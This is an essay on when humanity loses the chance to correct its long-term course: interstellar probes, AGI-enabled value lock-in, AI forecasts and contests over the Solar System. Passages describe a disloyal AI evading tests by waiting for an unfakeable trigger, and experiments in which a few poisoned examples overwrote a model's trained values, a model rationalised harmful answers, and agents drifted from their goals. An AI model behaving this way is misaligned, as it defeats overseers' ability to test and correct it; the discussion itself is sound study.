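A home government can correct an abuse in a distant colony only after three crossings, because the probe has to get there, news of the abuse has to come back, and an order has to go out. By the same reasoning, this is possible only within 5.5 billion light-years, a third of the distance a probe could reach, even if the probe travels at almost the speed of light and the abuse starts the day it lands. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so only about one in 27 of the reachable galaxies is that close. If a civilization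 settled every galaxy it could reach, its home government could never respond to events in about 96 per cent of them. Neighbouring colonies would have a better chance of correcting one another. Ord thinks nearby groups of galaxies could exchange messages hundreds of times before they lose contact.

Donders wondered whether waiting would still be wise once people could build probes faster than 0.5c, but by Ord's figures the reachable volume shrinks by only about one part in five billion each year. A delay of a million years would put 0.02 per cent of the galaxies out of reach, and a billion years about 20 per cent. Ord concludes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved what the civilization did in each galaxy by even one part in five billion. His figures don't cover the risk that a civilization might die out, or change for the worse, while it waits.

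The standard model may also be wrong. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey don't quite fit it. Another galaxy survey, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), has found signs that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, changes over time. *Cosmographic Footprints of Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025) puts the strength of that evidence at 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which other data are included. Physicists usually ask for five. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will eventually reverse.

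*Present Day Cosmic Acceleration from SDSS and DESI BAO* (2026) argues that DESI's shortage of nearby measurements explains an apparent hint that cosmic acceleration has already stopped. *Precision Constraints on New Dark Energy Parametrization from DESI BAO DR2* (2026) concludes that current data can neither firmly confirm nor exclude a future slowdown. Ord explains that if the acceleration stopped for good, there would be no limit on how many galaxies a ship or signal could eventually reach. Correction in distant galaxies would then be possible in principle, but would still take billions of years.

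### Why a message may change nothing

A message can always reach a colony, at least within the Milky Way, but its effect depends on what the colony took with it. To act on an order, a robotic probe needs a receiver that stays on, a way to verify that the order is genuine, and software that carries it out. If the probe left without these, nobody can add them by radio, because it can't receive the signal. People who launch a probe to escape control will naturally leave them out.

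Suppose two probes leave together at 0.99c for stars 200 light-years away, both designed to build mines run by artificial minds. Only one is programmed to accept new instructions from home. A year later, people at home discover that these minds can suffer, and they send a message telling the probes to change the design. It reaches both probes about 100 years after launch, roughly halfway through the trip. The probe that accepts instructions changes the design, and the other builds the mines as planned. The launches looked the same from home, but whether each probe could be redirected was decided before departure.

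Crewed ships are harder to control than uncrewed probes. The first settlers may promise to obey the home government, but they can switch off the receiver, and their descendants will not have made that promise. The home government can only send messages to persuade or threaten them, and a threat means little if the ships needed to enforce it are a century away.

In August 2025 Stone proposed that a central authority could revise its rules as knowledge advanced, "like a software update expanding at the speed of light". He saw a trade-off between making every known danger impossible and leaving room to adapt. A colony that accepts updates would also obey a home government that had turned cruel, or anyone who stole its codes. The builders could reduce this danger by making probes accept orders to stop an activity but never to start one. The home government could then close a cruel industry but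 not impose one, though a hostile government could still shut down harmless colonies.

Pursuit doesn't require the colony's permission if the pursuing ship arrives first or with enough force. The main advantage of a slow first launch is that it allows such pursuit, but this advantage disappears as probes approach the speed of light.

The table below shows what remains possible after four kinds of launch. The first three go to a star 10 light-years away, the slow ones at 0.1c and the fast one at 0.99c. The last goes at 0.99c to a galaxy now 10 billion light-years away. Pursuing ships travel at 0.9c in the first two cases and 0.999c in the other two.

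| Launch | Latest ship that arrives first | Latest message that arrives first | What people at home can do after the probe lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow crewed ship | 89 years after launch | 90 years | Send ships to persuade or force the settlers, until the colony can defend itself or launches ships as fast as those from home |
| Slow robotic probe | 89 years | 90 years | Send ships to dismantle it, ideally before it launches copies, which may take only decades; send orders for as long as its software obeys them |
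| Near-light probe within the galaxy | 33 days | 37 days | Send ships that arrive at least 10 years after they leave, perhaps to find a defended industry; send orders for as long as its software obeys them |
| Intergalactic probe | About 90 million years | About 100 million years | Nothing: the last message that can ever arrive leaves home after about 8 billion years, and the probe lands after about 16 billion |

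## Why might AGI fix a civilization's values before any launch?

People at home can correct a distant probe only if they want to, and some writers think AGI could produce rulers who never want to, long before anyone builds a starship. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, makes the fullest case. It argues that AGI would let people record a set of values exactly and build AI systems that faithfully pursue them. According to the paper, an institution built on such systems could last for at least millions of years if most of the strongest countries founded it and let it arm itself.

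### Recording the values

Writing lets people influence the distant future, but it preserves little of what they thought. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about technologies invented since. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect AGI to make it possible to store whole minds instead. These could be emulations, which are working digital copies of people's brains, or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing awkward cases with the founders. Either could answer questions the founders never considered, so the recorded values could be as complicated as the founders liked.

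A stored mind is a very long string of bits, and hardware occasionally flips a bit by accident. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and reset each bit to the value that most copies hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year, and that a machine makes this correction once a year. A terabyte of data would then fare as follows over a billion years.

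| Copies kept | State of the data after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing readable: each bit has flipped about a thousand times |
| 3 | About 0.3% of the bits are wrong |
| 5 | About 80,000 bits out of 8 trillion are wrong |
| 7 | A 24% chance that any bit is wrong |
| 9 | A one-in-a-million chance that any bit is wrong |

Each extra pair of copies cuts the expected number of errors by a factor of nearly 300,000. More efficient codes give the same protection with less storage. Similar methods work for computation. A machine can do each step several times on separate hardware and use the most common answer in the next step. For a calculation with w steps, the total work then grows roughly as w log w.

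The arithmetic assumes that copies fail independently, but one meteor could destroy them all if they were in the same building. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would therefore spread the copies around the world, and eventually through space, and replace any that were lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy the record.

### Carrying them out

Error correction keeps a file intact, but it can't stop an AI system's values from changing as the system learns. A system that runs an institution has to learn about the world, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, new experience might shift them. The three writers would guard against this by checking experienced systems against the stored originals.

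Suppose the founders banned certain weapons, and ten thousand years later someone invents a machine that may or may not count as one. The institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI judge and brief each separately, with the evidence in a different order. If they all agreed, the ruling would stand. If the answer depended on the order, something other than the founders' values would be deciding it. A judge that had learned a great deal would also have to explain its reasoning to a copy that had learned very little, and that copy could raise the alarm if it heard that a rule it had always wanted kept was being broken. MacAskill compares consulting such copies to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

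Ordinary work would need fewer precautions. The institution could often reset its AI workers to a state it had thoroughly tested. Researchers who needed years of experience could work under supervisors who spent less time on the subject and had to approve each new design. The institution could also test its systems in simulated crises.

A disloyal system might evade the tests by waiting for a signal that the testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising a system more closely whenever it meets such an input, and examining its internal computations for signs of bad intentions. They think it more likely than not that a determined institution could eventually build AGI transparent enough to be examined this way.

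If some argument kept unsettling the judges, the institution could refuse to hear it. It could halt philosophy altogether, and even technology. For suffering risks, this is the most worrying part of the scheme, because the refused arguments could include one showing that some neglected kind of mind can suffer. The scheme could also cause suffering itself. The writers acknowledge that constantly resetting and testing AI systems might be a moral catastrophe if those systems can be harmed, but they leave the question open because unscrupulous people might do it anyway.

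### Removing the old causes of change

Rulers have often wanted permanence and failed to get it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four things that brought past governments down or changed their aims, and explain why each might stop having that effect.

| Cause of change | Past example | Why it might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
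| Ageing and death | The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession caused most ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people ageing |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant power could use any invention before its opponents could, and inventions would eventually run out |
| Revolt | Coups succeed when soldiers join them or stand aside | AI soldiers with the regime's goals would do neither |

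Removing one cause of dictators losing power may not extend their rule much while the others remain. An analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing, presumably because most lose power in other ways.

Suppressing revolt might take a great deal of surveillance. By one estimate, renting computers with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Using that much computing power to watch each person all year would have cost $87,600 a person, or about seven times the world's annual output in total. The price of computation has historically fallen at least sixfold per decade. Two more decades at that rate would bring the cost below $2,500 a person, in a world that AGI might have made much richer. Current chips are approaching physical limits, though some further gains are expected.

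They doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch everyone so closely. It would have to stop others from acquiring weapons that could threaten it, and from leaving its territory to build a rival civilization in space. An interstellar launch would then need its permission.

Societies have always changed, but this is weak evidence about the future if the causes of that change are about to disappear. MacAskill's analogy is a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins but always stops with the ball in one slot. His argument is fair for the known causes of change, but there may be others. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

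### What they claim

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the arguments about storing values and fending off attackers solid, but are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal. They are most confident that a civilization could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could stop changing altogether. Lasting trillions of years would mean leaving Earth, which requires new technology and might lead to meeting aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they say the idea deserves a probability of at least 20 per cent.

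These claims are about what people could do. Hardly anyone may choose to build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change, and the claims don't imply that permanence would be good. Locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, but some stability may be needed to protect human rights or to stop bad values from taking over later. A good institution would plausibly be stable against everything except changes made in approved ways, such as voting or moral reflection.

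### Rulers, successors and star systems

MacAskill adds several routes to lasting influence. Some don't require a single institution to be in charge, but one that could keep a single ruler in power is immortality. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Such a regime would have no succession crises and might never end without outside interference.

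People could also fix values by designing their successors. He notes Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older generations die, and thinks moral progress may work the same way. If parents could choose their children's moral views, they might pass on the prejudices of their time, even without a dictator telling them to. A society indifferent to artificial minds could pass on that indifference too.

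People may also become able to rewrite their own beliefs. A zealot could choose to be certain of a religion whatever the evidence, and a partisan could prove loyalty to a party by making it permanent. Some of these changes would last because someone who wants to obey a teacher, and wants to keep wanting to, has no reason to reverse the change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn that advanced AI might also let a country bind itself to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating hurt the country itself. Baumann lists threats carried out in a conflict as a source of deliberate suffering, and a binding commitment would remove the chance that somebody relents.

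MacAskill worries about concentrated power because he thinks people who become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. He mentions that one might torture enemies for entertainment. A dictator could also avoid ever hearing an opposing view. But a distribution of power could last even if power weren't concentrated. If defenders permanently had the advantage over attackers, whoever first occupied a territory could keep it, and he thinks this might apply to whole star systems.

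### From ten years to forever

A government could make its rule permanent in stages. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can make it very likely that they will stay in power for ten years. They use those ten years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each term is twice as long as the last, seventeen terms add up to 1.3 million years.

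Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power declines. A regime with a 10 per cent chance of falling in every decade has about one chance in 38,000 of lasting a thousand years. If the chance of falling is instead 10 per cent in each doubling term, the regime has a 17 per cent chance of surviving all seventeen terms. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves with each term, the regime has an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

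In the last case, the chance that the regime will ever fall is 19 per cent when it takes power. If it survives, that chance drops below 1 per cent after the fifth term, 310 years later. The 1 per cent threshold places the point of no return then, though opponents had their best chance before the regime began. MacAskill thinks the point of no return might come well before anyone has the technology for permanence, and that escape velocity may already be achievable. He suggests that if the United States built superintelligence first and the resulting world order enforced its constitutional ideals, the Founding Fathers would have shaped the very long-run future.

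He expects the variance of the future's value to fall by a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future were equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, the variance would be 2,500, and a fall of a third would bring it to about 1,670.

That number is consistent with very different scenarios for the century. There might be a one-in-three chance that events settle the matter and a two-in-three chance that they settle nothing. Or events might be certain to shift the odds from 50–50 to about 79–21, in one direction or the other. In the second case, the century does not pass a point of no return, because the other outcome still has a 21 per cent chance. The estimate is MacAskill's judgement rather than a calculation, and it concerns the value of the future in general, so the figure for suffering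 could be higher or lower.

He bases this partly on when AGI is likely to arrive, citing 2025 Metaculus forecasts that gave a 77 per cent chance by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. The argument also depends on three conditions after AGI arrives: people must be able to set an AI system's goals and keep them from changing, some power or balance of powers must be secure against rivals, and somebody in charge must want permanence.

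### Can people set an AI's goals and keep them set?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if people never learn to set an AI system's goals, AI systems with unintended goals would probably end up in charge. That could also close off humanity's choices before any launch, though nobody would have chosen the result. However, they think lock-in requires solving only a relatively easy version of the problem of setting an AI's goals. The AI's values wouldn't have to match the founders' exactly, and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods because it would have no competitors.

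Hanson doubts that values would stay fixed even then. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that immortality doesn't produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal and often change their values greatly. Software doesn't age either, yet people keep changing it and it "consistently rots". Stored originals partly answer this objection because they could be asked what they meant, whereas a nation can't bring back its founders. But old software often fails because the systems around it have changed, and a stored original could likewise misjudge a world it no longer understands. Only a power with no rivals could avoid this by halting all change.

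Current AI systems provide some evidence about whether trained values last. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, taught a large language model about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships, using 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about dispatchers who followed it. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the most profitable choice agreed. When the two conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When they repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2 per cent) changed to favour profit over the charter, the model followed the charter 13 per cent of the time.

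The two versions were hard to tell apart in conversation and endorsed the charter about equally. Asking an AI about its values would therefore be a poor test of loyalty, though the change showed in situations where the model had to choose. The model also had trouble with rules that the later training left out. When that training demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses, the model followed the other two 53 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent for a model that had never read the charter. The documents it had read earlier included examples of dispatchers applying those two clauses, and reading the charter helped less when general descriptions replaced these examples.

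Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found another way that trained values can fail. They taught a model a short constitution, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests. The model learned to answer them, usually reasoning that the rules didn't cover the case. An institution that relied on AI judges to interpret its founding values would have to watch for this.

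Other training seems to last longer. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction, then tried to make it misaligned by training it to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of alignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had received no reinforcement training. Because of that choice of comparison, the researchers couldn't tell whether the good traits or reinforcement in general made the difference.

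An AI's goals may also drift over long use. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that were told to maximize profit in a simulated stock market while messages urged them to favour low-emission companies. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted from its goal over 30 rounds, while newer models, since superseded, hardly drifted at all. But when newer models were given GPT-4o-mini's record and took over for ten rounds, several drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. This matters for the plan to consult fresh copies of the original judge, because a fresh copy would need a record of what has happened, and a record written by a system that has drifted may pass on the drift.

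These experiments are limited evidence for a claim about millions of years. The models were far less capable than AGI, and none of the experiments included an institution that controlled who could retrain its systems and kept the originals. They do show that people can't yet reliably give AI values that survive careless or hostile retraining. This weakness could increase or reduce suffering risks. If a few hundred examples could overwrite an AI's good values, reformers who gained access to a cruel regime's systems could also change those systems' values. Progress in making good values durable would probably help make bad ones durable as well.

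### Can anyone be safe from rivals?

In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky calls this part of the argument one of the two weakest in his case that this century may be the most important ever. He expects advanced technology to remove most causes of change, especially if society consists largely of digital people (minds that run on computers). Their rulers could program a virtual world to reset itself whenever anything important changed. But a government with complete control at home could still face attack from outside. Karnofsky took this objection from an earlier post on Overcoming Bias and discussed it with Hanson in the comments.

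MacAskill gives three reasons why competition might end anyway. Whoever first automated scientific research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead. The great powers might foresee this and agree to divide the galaxy. Or settlements in space might prove easier to defend than to attack. Hanson doubts the first. In his review on Overcoming Bias, he says MacAskill's only scenario for one power taking over the world is a single AI system that rapidly outgrows all of humanity combined, which Hanson thinks unlikely. MacAskill has since argued that when growth keeps accelerating, even a small lead could soon become decisive.

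MacAskill also thinks values could become permanent without a single winner. Two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI to obey it, provided each could inspect the other's systems. Each could also fix its own values at home. A stable balance of power might therefore leave several permanent regimes, with none able to stop cruelty in another.

If no such balance forms, competition determines the outcome. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, notes that nobody chose the rise of agriculture, which spread because of competitive pressure. He finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid a similar future without a world government, strong cooperation between states or a strong advantage for defenders. Karnofsky reads Hanson as predicting a world that fills up with beings who must work nearly all the time just to survive, and notes that this future would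 be predictable even though nobody had locked it in. In that world, AGI would not have fixed anyone's values, and interstellar launch would matter more because it would spread the competitors beyond the reach of any later agreement.

Hanson also argues that no power on Earth could rule forever, because it would meet expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect any such meeting to be billions of years away. Such a meeting could end a regime long before the trillions of years claimed, but a cruel regime that lasted a billion years would still be a suffering risk.

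### Would anyone want it?

MacAskill thinks a secure ruler with loyal AI is unlikely to leave the future open for long, because people with power have so often tried to keep it and suppress rival beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Well-meaning people also have reasons to keep control, since giving it up risks handing it to fascists later. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that AI might make events move so fast that human leaders would need much greater stability just to live out their natural lives.

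Lock-in also becomes more likely over time. Karnofsky observes that an open society keeps getting chances to choose it, and that a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to make it indefinite. If the chance of choosing lock-in were 1 per cent per century, a society would have about a 63 per cent chance of doing so within ten thousand years. To prevent this, people might have to make openness itself permanent, with institutions strong enough to stop anyone from ending it.

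Hanson thinks such institutions are the greater danger. MacAskill's book proposes a "long reflection", perhaps centuries long, in which humanity would work out what a good society is before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. That would require a central power able to hold back competition. Hanson expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under competition, and suspects that many people favour regulation to lock in the values they already have. If he is right, a government set up to delay the first launch until people had settled their moral questions could itself fix the answers.

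## How long would the gap between AGI and the first launch be?

Whether AGI or the first launch is the point of no return matters in practice only if the first self-replicating probe would leave long after AGI. If it left two years later, the two deadlines would be nearly the same.

### Forecasts

AGI forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years, partly because they define AGI differently. In October the investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his annual State of AI Report with "AGI 2027" but did not define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares this with two forecasts that include definitions. In April Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave 2028 for AI that can take over the coding at an AI company, a milestone short of AGI. A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May gave a median of 2050 for AGI. The survey defined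 AGI as AI that beats experts in the top tenth at 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a person costs.

The panel may be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress most, and some of them are on the panel. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

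Forecasts of interstellar flight are much later. The median of 2248 that Stone quoted in June 2025 probably came from Metaculus' *When will a crewed spacecraft enter interstellar space for the first time?*. In December 2024 its 142 forecasters gave a median of 2244, with a 25 per cent chance of a date before 2113. But a crewed ship is a poor proxy for the launch that matters here, because it need not be able to build anything and only has to enter interstellar space, which the Voyager 1 probe did in 2012. Stone notes that the question specifies humans, and that people would send probes first.

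The Metaculus question *Will a von Neumann probe be launched before 2050?* (Jgalt, 2020) is a closer match. A von Neumann probe is a self-replicating probe. In November 2025, the 83 forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that one would be launched before 2050.

Neither question is conditional on AGI, so the answers combine guesses about when AGI will arrive and how much it would speed up spaceflight. We can partly separate these using Metaculus forecasters' 2025 estimate of a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045. If nobody can build a self-replicating probe without AGI, a 10 per cent chance of one by 2050 implies at most a 13 per cent chance in the cases where AGI has arrived by 2045. Together, the forecasts suggest that the gap would probably last more than five years. But different people answered the two questions, and many may never have compared their answers.

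### The case for a short gap

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. She expects a large population of superhuman AI agents to develop near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two after they start inventing technology much faster than humans can.

The best-known calculation behind such expectations is Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They argued that within decades people could start a project to settle every galaxy within reach. The project has five steps:

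1. Robots mine Mercury with solar power and throw the material into orbit around the Sun.
2. Factories turn the material into solar collectors, which power more mining, until a Dyson swarm (a cloud of collectors) surrounds the Sun.
3. The swarm powers fixed launchers, such as lasers or magnetic guns, so that probes need no fuel to leave.
4. Each probe coasts to its target and brakes with a rocket.
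5. It lands, copies itself, builds another swarm and sends probes to the rest of that galaxy.

They assume that machines do nearly all the work, that half of Mercury is usable, and that turning rock into working collectors takes five years. On their schedule the mining takes 31 years, and 99 per cent of the material comes in the last four. Stone, who has rebuilt the model, says it leaves out what it takes to refine material and build infrastructure, but he thinks the five-year delay might shrink to days or weeks after AGI.

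The title refers to the energy needed for the launches, which the Sun gives out in about six hours. To accelerate a mass m to speed v takes

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

At 0.99c, γ is about 7.1, so each kilogram needs 5.5 × 10^17 joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 joules a second. The table shows how long the Sun would take to emit enough energy to send probes at that speed to all of the roughly 20 billion galaxies Ord counts as reachable, or to 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, if no energy were wasted.

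| Mass of each probe at launch | One probe to every reachable galaxy | One probe to every star in the Milky Way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilogram | 29 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| 1 tonne | 8 hours | 40 hours |
| 500 tonnes | 165 days | 2.3 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg considered replicating machines weighing from 30 grams to 500 tonnes. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill says that minutes or hours of the Sun's output would probably be enough to send probes of up to a few hundred kilograms, including the fuel for stopping, to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy beyond it. At such speeds, even a perfect rocket that turned all its fuel into light would have to leave with 14 times its landing mass to be able to stop.

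A first launch would not need a Dyson swarm, though reaching everywhere would. Sending one tonne at 0.99c takes roughly as much energy as the world now uses in a year. Collectors near the Earth's orbit could gather that much in a year if they covered 38,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Switzerland, and captured a third of the sunlight. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, collectors would reach that capacity about 25 years before the swarm was complete, so energy is unlikely to delay the first launch by much once industry in space is growing.

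### The difficulty nobody has estimated

Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that, as Cotra claims, AI would improve very quickly once it automated AI research. Cotra also claims that enough of these AIs could build near-light-speed spacecraft within a couple of years, but Epoch AI finds that almost nobody has worked out how hard that would be. It suggests choosing a specific technology, stating how capable and numerous the AIs are, and then estimating how long they would need. Its example is a probe that lands in a new star system, copies itself from local material and launches the copies at a large fraction of the speed of light.

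The launcher shows why this work is needed. The energy for a launch at 0.99c could be supplied, but a probe pushed at a constant acceleration a needs a distance of (γ − 1)c²/a to reach its final speed. At 100,000 times the Earth's gravity, which would crush most machinery, this is nearly four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A laser pushing a sail needs no track, but it has to stay focused on the sail over that distance. For a launch at 0.5c with the same acceleration, the distance falls to 14 million kilometres, about 37 times the distance to the Moon. The first self-replicating probes may therefore be slow enough for a later ship to overtake.

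Epoch AI knows of only one person, Damon Binder, who has publicly combined detailed engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. He designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and found that the system could double in size within weeks. Nobody has done a similar analysis for a probe or its launcher.

Doubling times matter because industry in space would have to grow enormously. A reader of Stone's later post on competition for the long-term future calculated that a colony of a billion kilograms would have to grow about 10^14-fold to process all of Mercury, which is about 47 doublings. Stone called the five years in Armstrong and Sandberg's model "essentially the doubling time", but 47 doublings of five years each would take over 200 years. If 99 per cent of the material arrives in the last four years, the total must double about every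 seven months.

| Doubling time | Time to grow 10^14-fold |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 47 years |
| 7 months, as Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule implies | 27 years |
| 1 month, as Stone's reader supposed | 4 years |
| 3 weeks, within the range Binder found for solar power | 2.7 years |

The reader warned that the calculation ignores limits such as how fast waste heat can be removed. Stone suspects that a scarce material would slow growth first, perhaps one needed for computers, or the argon that some spacecraft engines use. Even if a robot economy can copy its solar panels in three weeks, it may take years to copy its chip factories.

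Epoch AI defends such estimates with an example that shows they can establish what is possible but not when it will happen. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation to show that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, but he could not have used it to predict that a rocket would reach space 41 years later. Epoch AI also answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence. It argues that if a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build something in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too.

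If AGI can run mines, factories and spaceyards without people, a gap of a few years to a few decades seems more likely than the two centuries implied by the Metaculus forecasts. This estimate is for how soon a launch would be possible. The actual launch could come later, since the owners of such an economy might have no reason to hurry or might agree to wait.

### Could a launch come first?

A spacecraft may leave for another star before AGI. GeekWire reports that the nonprofit Fermi Explorer Mission wants to launch a probe to Alpha Centauri by the end of 2029 for less than $15 million. The probe would carry at least a kilogram of payload, such as artworks or a small instrument, at about 24 kilometres a second and arrive in around 80,000 years. According to Centauri Dreams' *Fermi Explorer* (2026), it would first spend 12 years swinging past the Sun to gain speed, on a path that an AI system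 found. The group's co-founder Philip Johnston expects later ships to overtake it.

Nobody could recall the probe, since it would lose power after leaving the Solar System and be too small to track. But that would hardly matter, because it could not build anything or even stop. The same goes for faster probes on light sails. Turyshev and colleagues (2026) study swarms of gram-sized craft that would photograph a planet of Proxima Centauri as they flew past. Breakthrough Starshot is on hold, according to GeekWire.

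A small craft could cause the spread of wild-animal suffering that Tomasik worries about if it landed living microbes on a habitable planet and they eventually evolved into animals that suffer. But evolution from microbes to animals took billions of years on Earth, so later visitors would have plenty of time to intervene.

A crewed ship that could found a self-sustaining colony would matter more. But without AGI, its builders would have to send everything a small population needs to rebuild industry around another star. The ship would probably be slow, and a home civilization that later gained AGI could send something faster. A pre-AGI launch could be the point of no return only if the craft was too fast to catch or nobody at home wanted to catch it.

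### Industry around the Sun

The future could be settled after AGI but before the first launch, in a contest for control of the Solar System. Stone's later post treats this as the second of three contests, after control of the Earth and before control of the galaxy. He thinks someone could start building a Dyson swarm between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when AGI arrives, and take 20 to 60 years to finish it. When a reader asked where that range came from, Stone called it his subjective opinion, based partly on his unpublished version of Armstrong and Sandberg's model.

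Stone worries about the advantage of going first. If collectors double every d months, someone who starts h months early will have 2^(h/d) times as many as a rival who starts with the same equipment. A year's head start gives about three times as many collectors if the doubling time is seven months, and about 4,000 times as many if it is one month. In Stone's own example, a company or country spends $500 million on the first collectors, and he estimates that a rival who notices four years later would have to spend about $40 billion to catch up.

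A growing swarm of solar collectors would capture a thousandth of the Sun's output, about 20 billion times the power humanity now uses, after about four-fifths of its construction time. Stone adds that a swarm can shade any collectors further out, so rivals might keep building closer to the Sun until the heat stopped them.

Whoever controlled the swarm could also decide who left the Solar System. Stone imagines one group racing to Alpha Centauri while another builds collectors at home. The travellers would have no swarm to launch them, so they would need rockets or a laser to push their ship and later help slow it down. The group at home could cut off the laser, so that the ship arrived late or flew past. That group could then launch much faster ships of its own.

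Readers of his post raised three objections. One reader thought a year's head start would be decisive but very unlikely. This reader argued that anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, and that rivals would not wait a year, just as the United States would not choose to stop growing its economy for a century. Stone replied that a country trailing on Earth might still win by spending a much larger share of its money on space.

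Another reader guessed that growth on Earth alone could make one power dominant before anyone built much in space. If so, that power would also take control of the Solar System. Stone accepted that the contest for the Solar System might not matter much.

A third reader doubted that anyone could build a swarm in secret. Most of the technology doesn't exist yet, and the groups working on it are small and short of money. Developing it might take a joint effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to hide. Stone puts the chance that someone could disguise a swarm as an asteroid-mining business at only about 20 per cent, and doesn't think the disguise would last long.

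Even so, the Solar System stage is a serious candidate for the point of no return. The difference in power would stop people from correcting the swarm's owner, even though a signal crosses the planetary system in hours. An owner with billions of times everyone else's energy could ignore objections, prevent others from leaving and choose what every later probe carried. They could also cause an s-risk without sending anything to another star, by using that energy to run suffering minds.

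Stone thinks the contest for the Earth may determine about 70 per cent of the long-term future and the contest for the Solar System 30 per cent, leaving only a "rounding error" for the galaxy. If he is right, most of the chance to change course disappears with AGI, and the rest disappears when somebody dominates the Solar System.

In these figures, a future counts as determined only when one actor gains control of it, so they leave out lock-in by groups that scatter beyond any common government. Stone gives the galactic contest a small share because he doubts that any one group could win the whole galaxy if several powers still shared the Sun when the first ships left. He still thinks much could be lost there, and is about 90 per cent confident that unchecked competition over the galaxy would be a moral catastrophe.

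### Dividing the stars

If several powers do share the Sun, how they divide the stars may matter more than when the first ship leaves. MacAskill, who thinks the first owners might keep easily defended star systems indefinitely, considers three ways of dividing them:

- If whoever arrives first keeps a system, the strongest groups at the start of settlement would hold most of the galaxy.
- An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time.
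- A principled scheme could still go badly if its principles were wrong.

Owners might later sell or give away systems, but he expects the final distribution to depend heavily on the first one.

In June 2025 Stone expected attackers to win in the end, but his later post estimates that defenders have an advantage of about five to one, and perhaps as high as twenty to one. At five to one, a star system using a fifth of its swarm could hold off a similar system using everything it had. Defenders could surround themselves with debris that gave early warning and absorbed the first shots, and they could repair damage with local energy and material. An attacker 100 light-years away would see the defences as they were a century earlier, and would have to wait a century after a strike landed to learn whether it had worked.

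Stone thinks a newly settled system would be easy to attack for roughly its first 20 years, until its owners had built a small Dyson swarm. Even under a rule that the first arrival keeps the system, a settler might lose it to a rival who arrived five years later, but could probably keep it with a lead of several decades.

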